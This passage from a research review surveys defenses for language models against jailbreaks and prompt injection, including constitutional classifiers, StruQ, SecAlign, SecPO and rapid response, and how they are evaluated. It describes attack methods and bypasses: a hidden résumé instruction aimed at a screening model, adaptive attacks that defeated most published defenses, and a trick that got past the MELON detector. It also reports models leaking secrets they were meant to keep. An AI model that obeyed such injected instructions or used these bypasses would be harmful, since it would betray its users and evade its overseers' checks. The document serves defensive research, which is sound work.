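A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate classifier to monitor its conversations. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe such a system at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They had first tried fine-tuning models on successful attacks, but the protection didn't carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

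They produced the training data for the classifiers as follows:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers on each subject.
3. Other programs varied this text by translating it, paraphrasing it, and applying known jailbreak techniques, both one at a time and in combination.
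4. A language model wrote further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's output. The output classifier rechecks the answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through.

For the main test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from an unguarded model. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

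None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading, for example with long answers that scored points because of their length.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so some of its success probably came from blocking too much.

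Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. They tested it on 5,681 attacks that combined primitives and text transformations they hadn't used to vary the training data. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to under 5%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the system by 23.7%.

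This is good evidence that training on generated text can protect against unseen primitives. Adding more kinds of variation to the training data also generally made the classifiers more robust. But Sharma and colleagues chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak data set, which may have made the result look somewhat better. The test attacks were also fixed, although their makers had designed some to get around classifiers. The human attackers had faced only the prototype, so neither version had both a low refusal rate and thorough human testing.

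### A second generation of classifiers

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the missing test and found a weakness in the original design. Some attacks made the question and the answer each look harmless when read separately. These attacks also made the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another.

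The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It needed no special training, because the same kind of input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. The weakness therefore lay mainly in what the classifiers could read. The PDF detectors had a similar problem when an attacker put a malicious script on a path they didn't check.

Running a large classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues next used a small one to screen all conversations and pass suspicious ones to a larger one. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier applied to the guarded model's internal activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

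The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Relative running cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
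| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newer systems are probably more robust than the oldest. Red-teamers sent them 993,000 queries in total and found eight serious vulnerabilities. At the rate for the oldest system, they would have found about nineteen. The comparison isn't exact, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the bounty between tests. The differences among the three newer systems could easily be due to chance.

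No one in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system, but experts outside the program found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. When bounty participants find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

The gain in usability is clearer. In a December 2025 trial, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged one query in 2,000. That is a small fraction of the prototype's refusal rate, so indiscriminate blocking explains much less of the later results.

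### Instructions hidden in data

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page. For example, a job applicant might add a line of tiny print to a résumé telling the employer's screening model to give it the top score. The request can be harmless, so a classifier trained to recognize dangerous subjects won't necessarily help, and the model has to learn which text to follow instructions from.

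In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) separated the user's instruction from the data with special markers that an attacker can't type, then fine-tuned models to obey only the user's instruction. Half of the training examples were ordinary. For most of the rest, the researchers pasted an instruction from another example into the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the original task. The correct response was always the answer to the user's instruction. Making these simulated attacks takes almost no computation because it only requires joining pieces of text.

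Hand-written injections, including kinds absent from training, succeeded against the trained models at most 2% of the time, down from as much as 96%. The models did worse against attacks that search for effective wording. The success rate of TAP, in which a language model keeps revising the injection, fell from 97% to 9% on Llama but only from 100% to 36% on Mistral. GCG, the suffix search, still succeeded more than half the time on both.

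The researchers suggest that the training injections were too generic. Those injections were unrelated to the user's task, whereas 68% of TAP's injections against the trained models were closely related to it.

### Teaching the model what to avoid

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) kept nearly the same simple injections and changed the training objective. StruQ only makes the correct answer more likely. A language model can give an astronomical number of different answers, so this does little to make the attacker's answer less likely. SecAlign trains on both answers, using a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). For an input x, let a model's preference m(x) be the logarithm of how many times likelier it makes the user's answer than the attacker's. The loss is then

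$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_{\text{new}}(x)-m_{\text{old}}(x)\,]\big)$$

Here x contains an injection, m<sub>new</sub> is the preference of the model being trained, and m<sub>old</sub> is the original model's preference. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how sensitive the loss is. The loss falls as the model being trained develops a stronger preference for the user's answer than the original model had.

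The strongest optimized attack succeeded 89% of the time on the original Mistral-7B-Instruct, 27% after StruQ training and 1% after SecAlign training. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 97%, 45% and 8%. Training on the same kind of simplified attack therefore gave much more protection with a better training objective. When a defense performs poorly, the cause may be the training method rather than the simplified attack.

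The test was narrow, though, because the injection usually asked the model to print one particular word, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer began with that word. The researchers reported no loss of usefulness, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found some loss with both methods.

A later study, *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger loss in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. It traced part of the loss to the position of the training injections. SecAlign had always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When asked to read a file and adjust a rent payment, a 70-billion-parameter model trained this way returned an empty answer.

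Putting about half of the injections at the beginning instead raised task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, from 15.5% to 84.5%, while attack success rose only from 0% to 1.9%. The earlier 0% meant little, because an agent that does nothing can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. The new version was also trained on answers written by the original model. When the answers came from an older model, the trained model again completed only 15.5% of the tasks, even with the injections in varied positions.

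### When the attacker adapts

Most of the results so far come from fixed prompts or standard attack programs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses with methods they adjusted to each one. They used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient methods, and ran a contest with more than 500 people. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the papers that introduced those defenses mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

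Three of the twelve rely on training against attacks:

| Defense | What it defends against | Adaptive attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |

Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark with fixed attacks. Four other defenses were separate detectors, mostly small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The search attack succeeded 71% of the time against one of them and more than 90% against the other three. In the scenarios where the researchers compared human contestants with the search program, the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them and the program in 69%.

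Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on weak or ready-made attacks does not prepare a model for an adaptive attacker. They argue that the attacks must be optimized during training, and that even then training protects only against the kind of attack used. This is a fair reading of their results for StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, which were trained on very simple injections.

The results from Nasr and colleagues don't show that every defense trained on generated text would fail against new jailbreaks. The twelve defenses they tested did not include Anthropic's classifiers, which are much larger and learned from more varied attacks. The researchers also gave their attackers ample computing power and, against the detectors, the confidence score for each attempt, which a real attacker often can't see. They tested whether each defense could be broken but didn't measure how much effort it would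 take. They accept that detectors are still useful against less determined attackers.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a similar result on newer models. Researchers used an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and sent more than 20,000 attacks against nine setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed every secret they were supposed to keep.

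The only setup that withstood all 15,000 attacks without a leak used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it. This check probably works so well because its programmers knew what to look for. No equally simple rule could recognize every piece of dangerous advice.

### Training on stronger injections

Meta-SecAlign's successor, *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), did much better against adaptive attacks. It changed both the training attacks and the loss. It generated attacks with PAIR and selected the best of 240 candidates. SecAlign's developers had ruled out optimized attacks because GCG takes more than half an hour per example. *SecPO* runs the searches for all the examples in a training batch at the same time.

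The change to the loss fixes a problem with SecAlign's point of comparison. DPO measures progress relative to how the original model handles an injection, and the original model handles injections badly. SecPO instead measures it relative to how the original model answers when the injection isn't there:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{inj}})-m_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{clean}})\,]\big)$$

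Here x<sub>inj</sub> is the input with the injection, and x<sub>clean</sub> is the same input without it. Suppose the original model's preference is −20 with the injection and 100 without it, and training has raised the preference with the injection to 30. DPO compares 30 with −20, an improvement of 50. With β = 0.1, the loss is only 0.007, so training almost stops. SecPO compares 30 with 100, a shortfall of 70, which gives a loss of about 7, so training continues.

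The researchers applied both changes to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They tested it on AgentDojo with the strongest attack from the study by Nasr and colleagues, allowing 800 attempts per task. The attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign. The stronger training attacks reduced success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss reduced them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. The model showed no noticeable decline on nine tests of ordinary ability.

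These are large improvements, and the training did not include the test attacks. But two of the three test attacks are only partly new because they search for effective wording, as PAIR does. The third trains an attacking model with reinforcement learning. SecPO's developers ran all these tests. Meta-SecAlign also looked secure in its developers' tests, although those used weaker attacks, so an independent attempt to break SecPO would be valuable.

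The researchers also released their optimized injections. Training on this set reduced attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5 without any new search. Ready-made attacks can therefore help if they are strong enough, even if generating new ones during training works better.

Other researchers have also turned to stronger attacks for training. *LocalAlign* (2026) criticizes earlier injection defenses for training on templates and hand-written commands instead of attacks optimized to raise the loss. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains an attacker with a reward for variety as well as success. Without the reward for variety, the attacker can repeat one trick that works, and the defender learns to resist only that trick.

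### Responding after the first attack

If no training stops every new attack, a developer can still try to block each one soon after it appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a defense can adapt after seeing a few successful jailbreaks. The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each guarded by an input classifier. For each strategy, another language model used the observed example to generate similar attacks with different harmful requests, in up to 1,000 attempts. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on these variants and on harmless prompts.

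A classifier trained on generated variants of one example of each strategy reduced the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. Against modified versions of the strategies, the reduction was more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Training on the full set of variants, rather than only on copies of the observed examples, lowered the average attack success rate across both kinds of test from about 12% to about 1.3%.

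Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules to filter out the attacks. The rules worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against modified ones, probably because the rules matched wording details that an attacker can easily change.

The 15-fold figure is for variants of strategies the defender had already seen, such as the same approach with a different text encoding. It doesn't show that examples of five strategies would protect against a sixth. The test attacks also came from prepared sets, so the attackers could not study and adapt to the updated classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows how the updates work might design attacks to exploit them.

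Rapid response also depends on noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify a harmful answer after the model gives it, which is harder if the attacker disguises the answer or uses the jailbreak only a few times. They consider rapid response most suitable when an attacker needs many answers over a long period to do serious damage. If a single answer is enough to cause that damage, a later update cannot undo it.

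## What makes a simplified attack a good stand-in, and how can that be checked?

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested stand-ins on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware, then tried to explain why some worked and others didn't. They used three measures to compare how each stand-in and the matching real attack changed the same examples.

The first is direction. Each attack shifts an example by some list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two shifts is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The second measure, aggressiveness, describes how far an attack goes:

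$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here x is the original example and x̂ is the attacked version. The reference point x<sup>nn</sup> is the nearest original example that the model correctly classifies as the attacker's target class, and D is ordinary distance. The third measure is spread, the sum of the distances from an attack's examples to their average position.

For example, suppose a malicious file has features (0, 0) and the nearest harmless file has features (6, 8), a distance of 10. A real attack that moves the malicious file to (3, 4) shifts it by 5, so its aggressiveness is 5/10 = 0.5. A stand-in that moves it to (0.4, 0.3) shifts it by 0.5, so its aggressiveness is 0.05. The cosine between the two shifts is (3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3) / (5 × 0.5) = 0.96. The stand-in therefore moves the file in nearly the same direction as the real attack, but only a tenth as far.

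The table shows the measured values. The last column is the improvement in robust accuracy from training on the stand-in, divided by the improvement from training on the real attack.

| Data | Stand-in and real attack | Cosine | Aggressiveness of stand-in | Aggressiveness of real attack | Share of the possible improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
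| Offensive tweets | DeepWordBug, TextFooler | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Neris botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut botnet | PGD, FENCE | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Windows malware | PGD, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 with rules, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | −3% |
| Windows malware | MoEvA2 without rules, AIMED | 0.39 | 0.01 | 42.26 | −5% |

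Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that a stand-in helps only if it moves examples in the same direction as the real attack, about as far, and by changing the same features. The malware results fit this, since those stand-ins barely moved the files, and in a different direction from the real attack. But because both direction and distance differed, we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

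A high cosine is also not enough to predict success. Neris had a lower cosine than either text data set, yet its stand-in gave full protection. The two attacks didn't have to move examples a similar distance either. FENCE moved the Neris and Virut examples about four times as far as PGD did.

The published standard deviations, 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for MoEvA2 with rules, look swapped, because MoEvA2's 1,500 distances average 0.02 and can't vary by hundreds. If they are swapped, AIMED's standard deviation is 629.34, and a few extreme files may account for most of its average of 42.26.

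Spread may explain why the text stand-in helped only partly. For positive film reviews, the spread was 155,892 for DeepWordBug, which uses typos, and 267,629 for TextFooler, which uses synonyms, so training on typos probably didn't cover some of the positions that synonyms reach. But spread is a sum over examples, so it also grows with their number, and TextFooler may have had more successful examples. The average distance from the center would have been a better measure.

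The text figures are also weak because Dyrmishi and colleagues measured text in the classifier's last hidden layer. A model with two classes mostly needs to represent the difference between them there, so attacks that change its answer may look similar to each other in that layer even when their wording is very different.

All three measures require examples of the real attack, but fewer than training on it does. Generating 100 AIMED examples would take about 75 minutes, compared with nineteen hours for the 1,500 used in training. A defender with no examples has to rely on more general properties of a good stand-in.

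### Keeping what the attacker can't give up

An attack has to keep whatever makes it worth carrying out, such as the malicious script in a PDF. Keeping those features unchanged made altered feature vectors a much better stand-in for real PDF attacks.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues saw a related effect in their malware detector, which reads sandbox reports. Their simulated attacker could replace every kind of report entry except system functions. During training, they used a tool that finds the smallest part of a report that gets nearly the same verdict as the whole. The detector relied heavily on files at first, but as training went on it relied less on them and more on system functions. In a version that sorts malware into families, system functions became the most important evidence.

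The shift was only partial. In the version that separates malware from harmless programs, executed commands also became more important, even though the attacker could replace them.

A stand-in can also work without keeping the malware functional. The best training attack for the raw-byte malware detectors overwrote blocks of the file, and the resulting programs no longer ran. It may have worked because enough of the malicious code remained for the detector to learn from. Conserving essential features probably matters most when a simulated attacker could otherwise delete all evidence of malice.

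### Imitating a step that most attacks share

Vocoded speech and self-blended faces work as stand-ins because many systems for attacking with fake speech end with a vocoder, and many for fake faces end with a blending step. These stand-ins fail when an attacker's system skips or changes that step.

It is less obvious what step different jailbreaks could share, since a role-play story and a string of gibberish have little in common as text. They might still have similar effects inside the model. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for such effects using 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they calculated a "jailbreak vector" as follows:

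1. Run the model on a harmful request with the jailbreak and without it.
2. Record the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each prompt.
3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first.
4. Average the differences over 282 requests.

In four models that are easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different jailbreak types all pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities from 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating requests into Italian, which didn't jailbreak the model, and the other represented happiness.

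Ball and colleagues then took successful jailbreaks and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the model's activations while it answered. They tried vectors from the same type of jailbreak and from other types. They then calculated a harmfulness vector, the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless questions, and repeated the test after removing the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector. The table shows how many jailbreaks still worked.

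| Model | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 66% | 2.3% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57% | 2.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 61% | 0.1% | 29.6% |
| MPT-7B | 71% | 4.5% | 6.6% |

Even the vector derived from gibberish suffixes blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary language. On three of the four models, much of the effect depended on the harmfulness component. This suggests that many jailbreaks work partly by making the model represent a request as less harmful.

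If many jailbreaks push a language model's internal state in a similar direction, noise added in that direction during training could stand in for all of them, including ones nobody has written yet.

Blocking a jailbreak by subtracting a jailbreak vector is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it first appears. The subtraction adds back some of the harmfulness signal, which may make the model refuse more often regardless of how the jailbreak works. Adding the harmfulness vector made models refuse even harmless questions. The method also lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by 16 percentage points for Qwen, the model on which it blocked the most jailbreaks.

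The tests also covered only models that have at most 14 billion parameters and are several generations old. Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak reduced the harmfulness signal and how often it succeeded. They left out jailbreaks that use many examples or several turns of conversation, which may work differently.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the activations of five models to predict which attempts would succeed. When the training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and about 70% or better on the other two.

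Kirch and colleagues then left one attack method out of training at a time and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on a Mistral model with little safety training. The researchers conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt.

Both sets of results can be right, because Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Perhaps most jailbreaks push a model in roughly the same direction, but features specific to each method determine whether they succeed. If so, a stand-in based on the common direction would help against many new jailbreaks but leave gaps that are hard to predict.

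*Steering Beyond the Support* proposes building such a stand-in without examples of jailbreaks. The method searches for directions inside the model without supervision and uses them to simulate the activations of a jailbroken model. This avoids tying the defense to known attacks, but a defender would still need real jailbreaks to check whether the simulated activations resemble the ones those jailbreaks produce.

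### Covering the attacker's operations

Varying the order of known operations did little for the hardened Android detectors once the attacker gained new code fragments.

Other defenses did better against new operations. Anthropic's classifiers stopped most attacks that used unfamiliar primitives, and training on files with overwritten blocks of bytes prepared malware detectors for several kinds of file edit. Covering an operation's effects in training may therefore matter more than covering the operation itself, because a model may already be able to handle a new operation that changes its input in a familiar way.

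For Android malware, a defender can check before training whether the simplified attack switches on the same features as a new one. McFadden and colleagues recorded which features each code fragment switches on, so the defender can list the features for the training fragments and compare them with those for a new set. Suppose the training fragments can switch on 2,000 features and the new ones 2,300, with 1,900 in common. The defender should look first at the 400 features that only the new fragments can switch on, especially any that the detector treats as signs of a harmless app.

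Coverage also depends on the detector. In the same collection of fragments, 3,143 changed at least one Drebin feature, but only 1,739 changed any of the 379 features that the detector RAMDA originally used. A fragment that changes none of the features one detector uses may still be enough to fool another.

This check is harder for language models and for detectors that read raw audio or images, because nobody has a complete list of the features they use. Comparing internal activations, as Ball and colleagues did, is a partial substitute.

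### Avoiding accidental cues

A stand-in can contain clues that have nothing to do with the attack, such as those that resampling left in some of the vocoded speech. A detector that learns such a clue, often called a shortcut, looks accurate in training but fails when the clue is missing.

A model can be highly accurate on ordinary test data and still rely on shortcuts. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' antivirus model was 99% accurate on unaltered reports, but they could often fool it with as few as ten changes to a report. They recommend asking what could change about an example without changing what it is. A malicious program is still malicious if someone renames its files, so a detector shouldn't depend on file names.

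A simplified attack can be a useful stand-in even if it contains an obvious clue. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a proofreading tool on successful text attacks, it filtered out 87.4% of the examples from DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, and 7.3% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Training on the typos still gave some protection against synonyms, probably because typos appeared in both positive and negative reviews, so noticing one didn't help the model guess the label. In speech, the resampled recordings were all fake, so a model could label them correctly just by detecting the resampling.

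The remedy is to put genuine examples through the same resampling, compression or cropping used to make the fakes. To check whether the detector still relies on one of these steps, the defender can apply that step alone to genuine recordings and count the extra false alarms. If resampling alone raises false alarms from 1% to 30%, the detector has learned to treat resampling as a sign of a fake.

The clue can also be in the genuine examples, as with the silences in the ASVspoof recordings. The defender can test for this by removing the suspected clue from both the fake and the genuine recordings and checking whether the error rate rises.

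### Holding out attack families and later years

None of these properties guarantees protection, so the defender still has to test the trained model on attacks left out of training. A random split of the data is a poor test because examples of every attack end up in both training and testing. Kirch and colleagues would have greatly overestimated how well their probes handle new attacks if they had used only a random split.

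A better test is to leave out a whole family of attacks, train on the rest, and repeat this for each family. The families should group attacks by how they work, not just by name. For example, TextFooler and PWWS both substitute synonyms, so leaving out one while training on the other is an easy test. For speech, leaving out every system with a neural codec would be a harder test than leaving out one synthesizer while training on a similar one.

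The test data should also be newer than the training data. When McFadden and colleagues attacked ordinary Android detectors without access to their internal workings, the success rate depended heavily on the age of the detector:

| Malware in the test | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| From the same year as the training data | 70.0% |
| One year later | 78.7% |
| Two years later | 89.4% |
| Three years later | 95.4% |

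These tests used only malware that the detectors had caught before the attack, so the rise isn't simply due to malware they already missed. Testing a detector on data from its training year would make it look safer than it will be in use.

How apps are labeled can matter as much as their dates. McFadden and colleagues normally labeled an app as malware using a threshold of two detections on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products. When they raised the threshold to four, the attack's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%, partly because the attacker could train on a better imitation of the target detector. Success rates from studies with different labeling rules are therefore hard to compare.

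### Retraining the attacker

The attacks used to test a defense should come from a different attacker than the one that produced the training examples. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that new examples from the original attacker follow the same pattern as the old ones, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence of robustness. They therefore tested the finished detector with a new attacker.

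Reusing a fixed set of successful examples is an even weaker test. McFadden and colleagues trained an attack policy against one detector and then used it against others. When they reused files that had already fooled the first detector, 43.3% fooled the new one. When the policy instead altered each file afresh and could submit it up to 20 times, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. Against DRMD, the hardest detector to fool, the rates were 4.2% and 41.1% when the two detectors had little in common, so testing only with reused files would have made DRMD look almost immune.

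Tests should also vary how the attacker is trained. In the same study, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time when the attacker practiced on a detector of the same design as the target. The rate fell to 73.0% when the practice detector differed from the target in its design, its features and the year of its training data. A defender who tests only the second case may mistake the attacker's poor preparation for a strong defense. McFadden and colleagues also repeated each experiment with ten random seeds, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

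### Letting the attacker study the defense

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires an adaptive attack to come after the defense is complete. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker can adapt again. Otherwise the defender could keep patching the weaknesses that one attack finds and report the final score against that same attack, much like tuning a model on its test data.

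It isn't enough for defenders to say that they tried adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defenses whose developers had already attempted such tests. The paper concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

Attackers can succeed much more often when they know how a defense works. MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs an AI agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarize the data. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON treats them as the result of instructions in the data. Nasr and colleagues got past MELON 76% of the time using an automated search that had no information about this design. When they gave the search a full description, it found a simple way to raise the success rate to 95%, by telling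 the agent to ignore the hidden instructions if its task was to summarize.

Nasr and colleagues recommend testing a defense against both people and programs, giving them full details of how it works. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because an automatic grader is a model that an attack can fool. A failed attack proves only that this attacker failed, so the result is more convincing when researchers report how much time and computing power the attacker had.

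### Reporting the worst case and the false alarms

Suppose three attacks each get 20 of 100 malicious files past a detector. The average success rate is 20%, but if each attack works on different files, an attacker who tries all three gets 60 files through. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends counting the most successful attack on each example. If r<sub>a</sub>(x) is 1 when the model resists attack a on example x and 0 when it fails, the robust accuracy over n examples is

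$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\;r_a(x_i)$$

In the example, this gives 40%, while each attack on its own gives 80%. The average is still a useful measure against attackers who can't see whether an attempt worked or who get only one try, while the worst case fits an attacker who can keep trying. Evaluations should report results for each attack family alongside both figures, because a good average can hide one family that nearly always succeeds.

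Results from small tests need a margin of error. If none of 40 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successes.

A detector can also look robust because it rejects too much. Some of the successful injections that Nasr and colleagues found read like routine office notes, such as a policy requiring someone to delete a temporary file. They argue that a detector couldn't flag these without also flagging many more harmless messages. The defender should therefore set the detector's threshold before the test, use it for every attack, and report false alarms at that threshold on genuine inputs from the same period.
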